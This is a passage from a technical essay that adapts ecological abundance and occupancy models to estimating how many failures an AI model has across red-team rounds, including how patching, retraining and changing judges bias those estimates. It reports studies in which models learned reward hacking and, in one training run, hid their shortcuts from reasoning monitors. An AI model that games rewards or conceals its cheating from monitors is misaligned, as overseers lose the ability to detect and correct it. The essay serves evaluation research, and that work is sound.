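An analyst who assumes closure divides the second by the first and gets cp instead of p, then divides the mean count by cp and gets λ/c instead of λ. When fine-tuning replaces 30% of the failures, c is 0.7, so the estimated detection probability is 0.21 and the estimated average is 5.7 failures per category, or 286 in total. The errors cancel when the two estimates are multiplied, so the estimate of λp is still 1.2.

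With two rounds, no other estimator based on the counts can do better. The two means and the covariance determine the distribution of the counts. So every possible table of counts is exactly as likely with 200 failures, 30% of them replaced between rounds, and a detection probability of 0.3 as with 286 unchanged failures and a detection probability of 0.21. Maximum likelihood also converges on 286, and adding categories makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

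Huynh and Hwang prove their results for simpler data, which record only whether a visit found anything at a site. They show in Proposition 1 that, with two visits and c above 0, the maximum likelihood estimates that assume closure converge to λ/c and cp as the number of sites grows. The proof uses the records where nothing was found. In red-team terms, if the two rounds had no failures in common, the share of categories where both found nothing would be the square of the share where a single round found nothing. Shared failures make the actual share larger than this square, and the logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the square is cλp², which is also the covariance of the counts.

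This leaves little information in the running example. Testers would expect to find nothing in either round in 6.5 of the 50 categories if the model is frozen, 5.8 if 30% of the failures are replaced, and 4.5 if all of them are. The first two cases differ by less than one category.

Proposition 2 extends the limit λ/c to any number of visits for a moment estimator, which matches averages in the data to their theoretical values. (The preprint gives the limit of the detection probability as c, but its equations give cp.) Proposition 3 shows that under maximum likelihood, as c approaches 0, the estimated λ goes to infinity and the estimated p goes to zero, while their product still converges to the true λp. *Comparing N-mixture models and GLMMs for relative abundance estimation* suggests a similar explanation for unstable estimates from real counts, which is that the data determine the product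 of λ and p but not their separate values.

Huynh and Hwang expected the maximum likelihood estimate to converge to λ/c with more than two visits as well, but the estimates in their simulations were even higher. They generated 1,000 data sets for each combination of 200, 500 or 1,000 sites, five, seven or ten visits, an average of one or two animals per site, and detection probabilities of 0.25 or 0.5. As c fell from 0.75 to 0.25, the overestimate grew from 40% to 400%, compared with the 33% to 300% implied by λ/c. They did not explain the gap. The bias grew with more visits and with a higher detection probability. For c of 0.75 or less, none of the 95% intervals contained the true value in many combinations, although estimates of the product λp were nearly unbiased throughout.

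Huynh and Hwang have since developed the model further. Huynh, Schofield and Hwang (2024), in *Site occupancy and abundance models for analyzing multiple-visit detection/nondetection data*, describe c as a way to allow for transient individuals. Huynh, Royle and Hwang (2025), in *A flexible framework for N-mixture occupancy models*, replace the Poisson with a more flexible distribution. They call the closure assumption "stringent" and say that violating it biases the estimates.

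The split into Kᵢ and Mᵢⱼ fits birds passing through a site better than it fits a model under development. It assumes that a failure is either present in every round or present in just one. If each update replaces 30% of the failures, a failure can last for three rounds and then disappear, so neighbouring rounds share 70% of their failures, rounds two steps apart share 49%, and so on. Averaging the covariance over all pairs of rounds gives the following estimates:

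| Rounds | Average overlap between two rounds | Estimated total | Present in any one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 286 | 200 |
| 3 | 63% | 317 | 200 |
| 5 | 52% | 385 | 200 |

When the model changes between rounds, adding rounds makes the estimate more biased, because later versions have less in common with the first. Adding rounds is the standard way to make an estimate more precise when the model is frozen.

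### Five ways the model could change

Replacement keeps the number of failures constant, but patching and fine-tuning can also change it. The cases below start from the invented model, with 200 failures and a detection probability of 0.3, and change it once between two rounds. The estimator averages the two rounds' mean counts, squares that average and divides it by the covariance. It calculates the covariance around each round's own mean, so a general rise or fall in the counts does not affect the covariance.

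| Change between rounds | Mean count, round 1 | Mean count, round 2 | Covariance | Estimated total | Present in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.360 | 200 | 200 |
| (a) New failures replace 30% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.252 | 286 | 200 |
| (b) 30% vanish at random | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.252 | 206 | 140 |
| (c) Developer patches 80% of found failures | 1.20 | 0.91 | 0.072 | 774 | 152 |
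| (d) Developer patches every found failure | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0 | Infinite | 140 |
| (e) 60 new failures, no losses | 1.20 | 1.56 | 0.360 | 265 | 260 |

In case (b), the estimate of 206 is close to the number of failures before the change and nearly 50% above the number after it. The lower second count pulls the estimate down, but the loss of repeats pushes it up slightly more. If half of the failures vanished at random instead of 30%, the estimate would be 225 with only 100 present, so halving the number of failures can raise the estimate.

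Case (c) is the closest to ordinary red teaming. Round one finds 60 failures and the developer fixes 48 of them, which leaves 152. The general formula, with f for the repair probability, is:

estimated λ = λ(1 − fp/2)² / (1 − f)

The estimate depends much less on how many failures disappear than on whether they are the ones the testers found. The numerator reflects the drop in the mean count, which is small because the developer can patch only what the testers found. The denominator reflects the loss of repeats, which is severe because only those failures could have become repeats. If 48 failures had vanished at random, about 14 repeats would have remained and the estimate would have been 204. The patches leave about 4 repeats, which raises the estimate to 774.

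The estimate is therefore most misleading when the developer is good at fixing failures. At a repair probability of 0.5, the formula gives 342 failures when 170 are present. At 0.95, it gives about 2,940 when 143 are present. The estimate can still be far too high with more thorough testing. If the rounds detected 70% of failures instead of 30%, a repair probability of 0.8 would leave 88 failures and produce an estimate of 518.

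In case (d), the two rounds cannot have any failures in common, so the expected covariance is zero. The estimate breaks down in the same way when a bug tracker discards duplicates, except that here the duplicates no longer exist. In a real campaign with 50 categories, chance would make the covariance negative about half the time, giving an infinite estimate. The rest of the time it would be slightly positive, and the estimate would typically be around 540, with no sign that anything was wrong. Case (c) would give an infinite estimate in roughly a third of campaigns.

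Case (e) is the least harmful of the five. Every failure from round one survives, so the covariance is unaffected, and the new failures affect the estimate only by raising the second count. The estimate of 265 is close to the 260 failures now present but well above the 200 present at the start, so an analyst has to know which version of the model the estimate is meant to describe.

Maximum likelihood gives somewhat different estimates when the mean count changes, because it fits the whole pattern of counts with a single p and so attributes the rise or fall to chance. Dennis and colleagues' check for infinite estimates uses the pooled mean, which lowers the computed covariance whenever the means differ. Computing the covariance this way would raise the estimates to 237 in case (b), 1,088 in case (c) and 291 in case (e).

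### Letting the detection probability differ between rounds

An obvious response to a falling count is to treat the rounds as if they differed in effort. Each round then has its own detection probability, and the estimated total is the product of the two means divided by the covariance.

In case (b), this gives 1.2 × 0.84/0.252 = 4 failures per category, or 200 in all, which is the total before the change. The estimated detection probability is 0.30 for round one and 0.21 for round two. The second estimate is the true detection probability, 0.3, multiplied by the 0.7 chance that a failure survived the change. The counts cannot separate these two factors, because a model that lost 30% of its failures produces the same distribution of counts as an unchanged model that testers searched less well in round two. An analyst who knew from another source that p had stayed at 0.3 could divide the second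 mean by 0.3 to get 2.8 failures per category, or the correct total of 140.

In the earlier example of a count that fell from 60 to 42, the covariance is zero if the developer patched all the known failures and 0.252 if the testers had less time or the judge missed more. In principle, then, the covariance can distinguish successful patching from weaker detection. But random loss produces the same fall and also gives 0.252. In a campaign with 50 categories, even the difference between zero and 0.252 is less than two standard errors.

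When losses are random and new failures appear, a separate p for each round leads to a simple result for two rounds:

estimated total = initial total + (new failures / φ)

Here φ is the chance that an initial failure survives. In case (e) every failure survives, so the estimate is 200 + 60 = 260, the number present in round two. In case (a) it is 200 + 60/0.7, or 286. Neither estimate equals the number present in round one, and the estimate in case (a) also exceeds the 260 failures that ever existed. The formula does not cover patching, because patches remove failures that testers found. In case (c) the estimate falls only from 774 to 760, and in case (d) it is still infinite.

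### Simulations with moving animals

Ecologists have tested N-mixture models on simulated populations of moving animals. Nothing in these studies targets the animals that observers saw, as a patch targets the failures that red-teamers found, so the studies apply more to cases (a), (b) and (e) than to (c) and (d).

*Bias in the estimation of bird density and relative abundance*, by Bayne, Lele and Sólymos, shows that movement alone can inflate an estimated total. In their simulation, birds moved within fixed territories on an island with 100 circular survey sites of three hectares each. Observers visited each site up to ten times and never missed a bird inside the circle, so the correct detection probability was 1 and the counts needed no adjustment. For birds whose territories were at least as large as the survey site, the N-mixture model overestimated the population by 200% to 300%, while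 the plain average count had little bias.

The statistical model treats a bird that is elsewhere in its territory as one the observer missed, so it tends to count every bird that sometimes enters the survey circle as though it were always there. A red team can have the same problem with failures near its rerun threshold, which count as present on some occasions but not on others. The estimate would include each of these failures in full, even if the AI model stayed the same between rounds.

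Movement can also distort comparisons between habitats. In one of these simulations, the first habitat had three times as many birds as the second, but the birds in the second had territories three times as large. With fewer than four visits, the N-mixture model estimated more birds in the second habitat. If one half of a red team's categories changes more between rounds than the other, the estimates could likewise show more failures in the half that has fewer.

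Fogarty and Fleishman (2021), in *Bias in estimated breeding-bird abundance from closure-assumption violations*, simulated birds that arrived or left permanently, which is closer to what happens to a model's failures. They compared the estimates with three definitions of abundance: the birds present at the start, those present all season, and the "superpopulation" of all birds ever present. Fairly small violations of closure often biased estimates of the first two by more than 20%, but estimates of the superpopulation were relatively unbiased when the detection probability was at least 0.65.

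For a red team, the superpopulation is the set of failures that existed in any version it tested, including those that are now gone. Its size covers the whole campaign, but a release decision concerns the last version. The condition on detection is also hard to meet, since the detection probability in the running example is only 0.3. The raw counts would not help either, because Fogarty and Fleishman found them highly biased when the detection probability was 0.4 or lower.

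*Simulation-based assessment of the performance of hierarchical abundance estimators* (Bollen, Casaer and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in simulated camera-trap data. The study simulated groups of animals that moved like wild boar and fitted three models to the resulting photographs. Royle's model consistently overestimated the number of animals. In the median scenario, only 3% of its estimates were within 50% of the true abundance, while 40% were within 50% of the number of animals that had used a site at least once. The lack of closure explains only part of the overestimate, because the cameras sometimes counted the same animal twice and the model overestimated closed populations too.

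Some studies vary the counts without specifying which animals came or went. In a student paper, *A Robustness Study of N-Mixture Models in Estimating Animal Population Sizes*, Hemmer (2010) randomly raised or lowered simulated counts by small amounts at each visit. With 50 sites and a detection probability of 0.5, the median estimate for 250 animals rose from 252 to 295 under mild noise and to 666 under stronger noise. With 20 sites and a detection probability of 0.25, the estimate for 40 animals rose from 42 to 250 and then to 1,597. In *An evaluation of the Bayesian approach to fitting the N-mixture model*, Toribio, Gray and Liang (2011) also found that Bayesian estimates were sensitive to extra variability within sites.

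Maximum likelihood uses the variation within each site as well as the covariance between visits. A binomial count with a high p varies little from visit to visit, so extra variation tends to lower the estimate of p and raise the estimated population. The covariance argument does not explain these results, because noise that is independent from visit to visit leaves the average covariance almost unchanged. *On the robustness of N‐mixture models* (2018) found that small amounts of double counting, or small unmodelled changes in population size or detection over time, can cause large errors.

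A red team could add such noise without any change to the model. One tester might be ill in the week assigned to Portuguese, or a new attack might work well on medical questions in only one round. Knape, Arlt and colleagues (2017), in *Goodness of fit checks for binomial N-mixture models*, simulated this kind of variation at 200 sites with five visits each, drawing a new detection probability, averaging 0.25, for each visit to each site. When detection varied a lot, the standard Poisson model strongly overestimated abundance, in some settings by a factor of two or more. The negative binomial model did so even when the variation was small.

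### When the estimate is too low

The estimated total is biased upward only when the covariance is too small. Several features of red teaming increase the covariance, which can hide the upward bias from a changing model or turn it into a downward bias.

The estimated total can be far too low when some categories have more failures than others. With the fairly unequal categories used earlier (a negative binomial distribution with α = 2), the covariance for the frozen version rises from 0.36 to 1.08. The Poisson formula then gives a total of 67, although the two rounds have already found about 102 distinct failures. Maximum likelihood estimates cannot fall below the highest count in each category, but they are still far too low. In simulations of animal counts by Knape and colleagues, the Poisson model underestimated abundance by more than 50% when sites were highly unequal, which was little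 better than the underestimate of about 60% with no correction for missed animals.

Differences in detection have the same effect if they persist from round to round. Suppose the testers are fluent in half of the languages and find 40% of the failures there, but only 20% in the rest. The average detection rate is still 0.3, but the covariance rises to 0.56 and the estimate falls from 200 to 129. Failures within a category can also differ in how easy they are to find. If half of them have a 0.5 chance of discovery and the other half 0.1, the estimate is 138, because testers keep finding the easy ones and the repeats make it look as if few others exist.

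Variation in detection can make the estimate too low or too high. The estimate is too low if the testers are weak in Portuguese in every round, but the maximum likelihood estimate is too high if they are weak in a different language each round.

Testers also raise the covariance when they retry what worked before. Suppose that in round two they have a 0.6 chance of finding any failure already on the list and a 0.3 chance of finding any other. On a frozen version, the estimate falls to 132. If they also rerun every recorded prompt and add the results to the round's count, it falls to 109, barely above the 102 failures they have found. Replay is useful for tracking known failures, but its results do not belong in the count from a fresh search.

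Two opposite errors can cancel in the data. Suppose the developer patches half of the found failures, and testers are twice as likely as before to find the rest. Both mean counts are then 1.2 and the covariance is 0.36, the same as for a frozen version tested by people who had never seen the first log. The estimate is 200, although only 170 failures are present.

Unequal categories can also turn the infinite estimate of case (d) into a dangerously low one. If the developer patches every known failure, the two rounds have no failures in common, but categories with many failures still tend to have high counts in both rounds. With α = 2, the covariance is 0.504 and the Poisson formula gives a total of 103. The two rounds have found 102 distinct failures, so the campaign appears almost complete, even though the testers have missed 98.

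## What fine-tuning and patching do to a model's failures

When a model changes between rounds, the resulting error in the estimated total depends on how many failures each update removes, how many it adds, and whether it removes the ones the testers found. Searches up to early December 2026 found no public campaign that tracked a list of individual failures through successive patched versions of one model. The evidence comes from attacks that researchers repeated on newer models, from small models that they trained many times, and from software. Most of it measures how often attacks succeed rather than how many distinct failures exist.

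### Changes that nobody intended

Retraining a model changes some of its failures by accident, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 150 small language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 collections of training text, they used three models that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and an automated judge recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

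| Difference between two models | Correlation of failure rates across prompts | Success on the second model of the prompts that worked best on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Order of safety-training examples | 0.984 | 99.4% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 93.1% |
| Pretraining run and training text | 0.779 | 91.9% |

The last column covers the 10% of prompts that broke the first model most often. It gives their success rate on the second model as a percentage of their success rate on the first.

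These results give a rough idea of φ, the chance that a failure survives an update. If failures are rare and their number stays the same, φ is close to the correlation between a failure's presence before and after the update. Chang and colleagues correlated failure rates rather than presence, so the conversion is approximate. Taken at face value, repeating the safety training would raise the estimate in the running example, which has 200 failures, to about 203, and a new pretraining run would raise it to about 247. A new base model therefore distorts the estimate much more than a light fine-tune does, as long as the fine-tune isn't aimed at the known failures.

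Broad weaknesses survived better than narrow ones. Some of the prompts combined 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, which are standard wordings wrapped around a request. On these prompts, the correlation between two models was 0.210 higher if they shared a pretraining run. The difference grew to 0.525 when the team subtracted the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request, leaving only the effects specific to each combination. A red team that counts every combination as a separate failure would therefore see more turnover after a new pretraining run than one that counts templates. Templates also changed rank, and the best one for a given model remained the best in 67% of pairs after new safety training and in 27% after new pretraining.

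The order of the safety-training examples also accounted for 19% of the variation in how often models failed overall. When the overall failure rate rises or falls, many failures can cross the rerun threshold at once, so the number counted as present can change noticeably even when the ranking of prompts hardly changes.

These models had at most a billion parameters, and the judge recorded refusals, not harm. The models in each pair were also trained separately from a common starting point, whereas a developer usually makes a patched version by training the attacked version further. A patched version probably has fewer accidental differences from the attacked version, and more deliberate ones, than the models in these pairs had from each other.

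### Repairing the failures that testers found

*For Research Purpose Only* (2026), a study of a new attack, comes closest to a public before-and-after test of the repair probability, f. The researchers tried the attack on leading models in May 2026, disclosed it, and later tried it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, where it was much less effective but still worked some of the time. This is consistent with a partial repair, but GPT-5.6 Sol differs from the earlier models in many other ways, so the result doesn't give a value for f.

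Two older attacks in the same follow-up rely on very long prompts, which OpenAI's filters blocked before they reached the model. A filter can remove a failure from the deployed system while the weakness stays in the model's weights, so the failure could return if the developer loosened the filter.

A team that checks a patch with a single rerun will tend to overestimate f. For example, a patch that cuts a prompt's failure rate from 80% to 10% will pass a single rerun nine times out of ten. In one experiment, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request, and a language-model judge put the attack success rate at 50%. The paper concludes that repeated sampling can expose unsafe behaviour even when the model refuses at first.

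In ordinary software, f can be close to 1. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, a batch of bug reports, each with a small test case that triggered the bug. Mozilla's engineers fixed every security-sensitive bug in the batch, according to its *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. This takes a lot of work, and *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. A language model has no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct, so these repair rates are a poor guide to fine-tuning.

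### Fixes that reach failures nobody found

A fix in Firefox also removed a whole class of failures. Security researchers had reported several ways to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page, by tampering with shared objects that more privileged code relies on. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each report separately. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that when Mozilla later used AI models to look for escapes, their logs showed many similar attempts, which the new design blocked. Some of those attempts might have succeeded if Mozilla had fixed only the reported escapes.

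It is less clear that patches to language models generalise in this way. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 models on situations where an action starts out safe and new information then makes it harmful. Models often stuck with the original action, at a rate 17.4 percentage points higher in safety tasks than in common-sense tasks. In many of these failures, the model had correctly predicted the consequences. Models that scored well on the original situations did not always do well on the changed ones. The study did not involve patches, but it gives a reason to doubt that a model trained on corrected answers will also behave well in similar cases.

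A fix that generalises can make the estimate worse. Suppose patches remove 80% of the found failures in the running example, plus 30% of the unfound failures in every category where the testers found something. Round two then starts with about 123 failures, compared with 152 if the patches remove only found ones. But the expected covariance drops from 0.072 to about −0.02, so the estimate rises from 774 to infinity. Categories where the testers found something lose extra failures while the rest keep all of theirs, so a high count in round one tends to be followed by a lower count in round two.

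### New and returning failures

Researchers who study model updates call a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as

NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right).

Overall accuracy can improve while this rate is well above zero. The study uses multiple-choice and mathematics questions, but a red team could define the same rate for prompts that the old version answered harmlessly.

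Even a low rate matters, because most prompts draw harmless answers. In the earlier round of 5,000 attempts, 4,920 outputs were harmless. If an update turned 1% of those harmful, it would add 49 harmful outputs. That is about as many as the 48 failures the developer removes by patching 80% of those found, although some of the 49 might be instances of the same failure. A team that reran only its recorded failures would miss all the new harmful outputs.

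The flip rate is also harder to measure in red teaming. In the study, each model was set up to give reproducible answers, so every flip reflected a difference between versions. With random outputs, some prompts would seem to flip even if the model hadn't changed.

Ordinary training on one task can create failures in unrelated areas. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated an earlier reward-hacking experiment on open models. In reward hacking, a model learns to score well in training by cheating, for instance by passing a test without solving the problem. The models learned to cheat consistently. They then misbehaved egregiously in other ways on some evaluations, but the effect was neither high nor consistent across all evaluations. If such failures appear in clusters, they violate the Poisson assumption.

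### Failures that become harder to see

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. If the report is right, training has reduced a whole class of failures, including cases that no tester recorded. But measured cheating can also fall because the cheating has become harder to detect.

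In a training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute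 to any production model.

A monitor that relies on the model openly mentioning its shortcuts would have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start of this run and 63.6% at the end. If the detection probability in the running example fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 0.3 to about 0.215. A second round would then find 43 of the 200 failures, about as many as it would find if a patch had instead removed every known failure.

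The loss is serious because written reasoning is a good source of evidence. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o look for reward hacking in a more advanced model's programming work. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Training can also make the reasoning misleading even when it doesn't penalise mentions of cheating. In the open-model experiment on reward hacking, the researchers added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version. The model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

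### Testers who get better

Failure counts can also change because of the testers and their tools. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models that stayed the same. For attacks written in languages with little training data, a judge that matched keywords gave a mean success rate of 96.0%, while a language model with a detailed scoring guide gave 2.7%. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks. A red team that upgraded its judge between rounds could easily mistake the resulting drop in measured failures for a successful patch.

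The clearest example of a stronger tester comes from software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox, 14 of them of high severity. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, 180 of them of high severity. Mozilla fixed these 271 bugs in Firefox 150, as it announced in *The zero-days are numbered*.

This rise could have happened without any new bugs. If Firefox contained the same bugs both times, apart from the 22 that Mozilla had fixed, the second search only had to be 12 or 13 times as likely to find any given bug, almost regardless of how many bugs there were. Mozilla credits the higher yield to more capable models and to better software for steering them, checking their findings and filtering out false alarms. Its published bug reports include a 15-year-old bug and a 20-year-old bug, both of which many earlier searches must have missed.

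Mozilla also gives a breakdown of its fixes that helps separate the effect of changes in testing from that of changes in the code. It shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The April total included 41 bugs reported from outside and roughly 37 that Mozilla found with older techniques, such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many unexpected inputs. If the code had become many times buggier, the older techniques should have found many times more bugs too. They found only slightly more than the monthly total for 2025, so most of the increase probably came from the new method.

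The later counts are no easier to interpret. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports another batch, found by a different company's model. Mozilla wrote in April that "the defects are finite", which is surely right, but we can't estimate how many there are from the counts of 22, 271 and 81. Each search reported only new bugs, so the series contains no repeats, and the testers, the code and the parts of the browser searched all changed between searches.

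Mozilla has also changed how it publishes its counts. In Firefox 150, it grouped 316 internally discovered bugs under three CVEs, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities. According to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, it now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally. They warn that CVE counts alone "are not a reliable measure of security", because vendors do not have to assign a CVE to a bug they discover themselves.

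### Which quantity each effect changes

| Effect | Quantity | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch removes found failures | f | *For Research Purpose Only* | Compares different models and gives no repair rate for individual failures |
| A patch removes related failures that nobody found | φ | Mozilla, on sandbox escapes | Concerns software and gives no rate |
| Retraining replaces failures by accident | φ and new failures | Chang and colleagues | Covers only small models |
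| An update adds or restores failures | New failures | *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* | Measures rates of misbehaviour, not the number of failures |
| Failures become harder to see | p | Google | Describes one small training run |
| Testers or judges change | p | Nguyen and colleagues; Mozilla | The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up |

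The evidence is weakest for repair and for new failures. Developers could estimate f by rerunning the failures in their own logs after each patch, and publishing the results would supply much of the missing evidence on repair. New failures are harder to measure because finding them requires a fresh search of the new version, which will miss some.

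## Estimating how many categories contain any failure

A red team can avoid many counting decisions by recording only whether each round found any failure in a category. Testers then don't need to decide whether two transcripts show one failure or two, and they can leave a category as soon as they have confirmed one failure there. The team uses these records to estimate occupancy (ψ), the share of categories that contain at least one failure. Ecologists built models for such yes-or-no records because checking whether a species is present at a pond takes much less effort than counting its members.

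The share of categories that contain a failure depends on how finely the team divides its test space. In the running example, with 200 failures scattered independently over 50 categories, about 98% of the categories contain at least one failure. If the team divided the same space into 400 categories, only 39% would.

False alarms also distort this estimate more than they distort a table of counts, because a single one makes a clean category look faulty. If each round made 100 attempts per category and the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless outputs, about 90% of the clean categories would receive at least one false flag per round. The models below assume there are no false flags, so confirming each flagged failure is especially important here.

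### The binomial occupancy model

If surveyors never find a species at a site, either it is absent or they missed it every time. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating site occupancy rates when detection probabilities are less than one*, built a model from these two possibilities. In red-team terms, a category contains failures with probability ψ, and each round finds at least one of them with probability q. (Their paper uses the letter p for q, but p already stands for the chance of finding one particular failure.) If five rounds find something only in the second and the fourth, that record has probability

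ψ × (1 − q) × q × (1 − q) × q × (1 − q).

If all five rounds find nothing, the probability has a term for each explanation:

ψ(1 − q)⁵ + (1 − ψ).

The likelihood multiplies these probabilities over all the categories. With T rounds, of which yᵢ find something in category i, it is

L(ψ, q) = ∏ᵢ { ψ q^yᵢ (1 − q)^(T − yᵢ) + (1 − ψ) I(yᵢ = 0) },

where I(yᵢ = 0) equals 1 if no round found anything and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this a zero-inflated binomial model, because the clean categories add extra zeros to an ordinary binomial distribution.

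With two rounds, an analyst can solve it by hand. Let d₂ be the number of categories where both rounds found something and d₁ the number where exactly one did. Then:

ψ = (2d₂ + d₁)² / (4d₂R)

q = 2d₂ / (2d₂ + d₁)

Suppose 35 of 50 categories contain failures and each of two rounds finds a failure in half of those 35. The expected counts are 8.75 categories found twice and 17.5 found once, and the formulas give ψ = 0.7 and q = 0.5. This is capture-recapture with categories in place of animals. Each round is expected to find 17.5 categories, so the estimated total is 17.5 × 17.5/8.75 = 35. The team can tell which categories it found twice because categories, unlike unmarked birds, have names.

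Two rounds still give a rough answer. In this example, the standard large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 7 categories after two rounds and 3 after five. MacKenzie and colleagues simulated 243 combinations of conditions with 20 to 60 sites. With five or more visits, the estimates were reasonably unbiased if each visit had at least a 0.3 chance of detecting the species at an occupied site. With two visits, the chance had to be at least 0.5.

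When detection was poor, some estimates reached 1. Their standard errors, which the researchers calculated by resampling the sites, were very small, so some of the worst estimates looked precise. MacKenzie and colleagues advise caution about estimates very close to 1 when detection is below 0.15, particularly with fewer than seven visits.

They also applied the model to volunteers' records of calling frogs and toads at 29 wetlands in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 34% of the sites, and the model estimated that toads occupied 49%. To satisfy the closure assumption, the researchers kept only the records between the first and last dates on which anyone heard a toad. The equivalent for a red team would be to analyse only rounds run on a single frozen version. Missing records are less of a problem. About 90% of the possible site visits never took place, but the likelihood leaves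 those out, so testers do not have to cover every category in every round.

### Inferring the number of failures from yes-or-no records

The binomial model treats all faulty categories as equally easy to find, but a category with many failures gives testers more chances. Royle and Nichols (2003), in *Estimating abundance from repeated presence–absence data or point counts*, made this explicit. If a category holds N failures and a round finds each one independently with probability p (their r), the chance of finding at least one is

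q = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.3, this is 0.3 for a category with one failure and 0.76 for a category with four. Categories with more failures therefore tend to produce finds in more of the rounds, and the pattern of finds carries information about N. Royle and Nichols give N a Poisson distribution and sum over its possible values:

L(λ, p) = ∏ᵢ Σ_N { Poisson(N; λ) × Binomial(yᵢ; T, 1 − (1 − p)^N) }

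Occupancy, ψ, is now determined by λ instead of being a separate parameter. Under a Poisson distribution, a category is empty with probability e^(−λ), so ψ = 1 − e^(−λ).

Ignoring the differences between categories makes the estimate of ψ too low. Testers keep finding something in the worst categories, which makes q look higher than it is elsewhere. The binomial model had this bias in all of Royle and Nichols's simulations. In the running example, it would estimate 46 faulty categories after two rounds on a frozen version, when about 49 are faulty.

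The choice of model can matter more than this. In the example with 35 faulty categories, two rounds find nothing in 23.75 of the 50, or 47.5%, and a single round finds nothing in 65%. Huynh and Hwang give a formula for fitting the Royle–Nichols model to two rounds, which amounts to:

a = −ln(0.65) = 0.431

b = −ln(0.475) = 0.744

λ = a² / (2a − b) = 1.58

This λ implies a ψ of 0.79, or 40 faulty categories, where the binomial model gives 35. Both models reproduce the expected records exactly, because two rounds sort the categories into only three groups (found twice, once or never), and either model can match all three group sizes by adjusting its two parameters. An analyst would need more rounds, or a good reason to believe one of the models, to choose between 35 and 40.

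Royle and Nichols compared the models on yes-or-no bird records. The records apparently come from the same 1991 roadside survey that Royle later analysed as counts, but they cover 11 visits and his later analysis covered ten. The last column below shows how much better the Royle–Nichols model fits, measured by a version of AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters.

| Species | ψ, binomial | ψ, Royle–Nichols | Birds per stop, λ | Improvement in AIC |
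|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood thrush | 0.90 | 0.89 | 2.21 | 74.6 |
| Ovenbird | 0.86 | 0.89 | 2.24 | 110.1 |
| American redstart | 0.84 | 0.89 | 2.17 | 12.8 |
| Hermit thrush | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 4.8 |
| Gray catbird | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 2.6 |

The Royle–Nichols model fits every species better, some of them much better, but the occupancy estimates differ by at most 7 or 8 percentage points. The abundance estimates are fairly close to Royle's Poisson estimates from the full counts. The negative binomial again does badly, estimating 29.7 wood thrushes per stop.

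However, the Royle–Nichols model attributes all differences in detection between categories to differences in the number of failures. A category with one blatant failure that testers find 76% of the time would produce the same records as a category with four failures that are each found 30% of the time. *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys* reports a similar problem with birds. Detection depended strongly on where a bird was relative to the survey point, so it was only weakly related to the number of birds. The study urges caution in using detection as a proxy for abundance.

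### Categories that are always empty

Safety training might leave some categories with no failures at all, while the rest have a Poisson number. The zero-inflated N-mixture model allows for this by adding a separate ψ to the Royle–Nichols model:

L(ψ, λ, p) = ∏ᵢ { ψ f(yᵢ) + (1 − ψ) I(yᵢ = 0) }

Here f(y) is the Royle–Nichols probability of finding something in y of the T rounds. Haines (2016), in *A Note on the Royle-Nichols Model for Repeated Detection-Nondetection Data*, showed that its infinite sum over N reduces to a finite one:

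f(y) = C(T, y) e^(−λ) Σₖ C(y, k) (−1)ᵏ exp{ λ(1 − p)^(T − y + k) }

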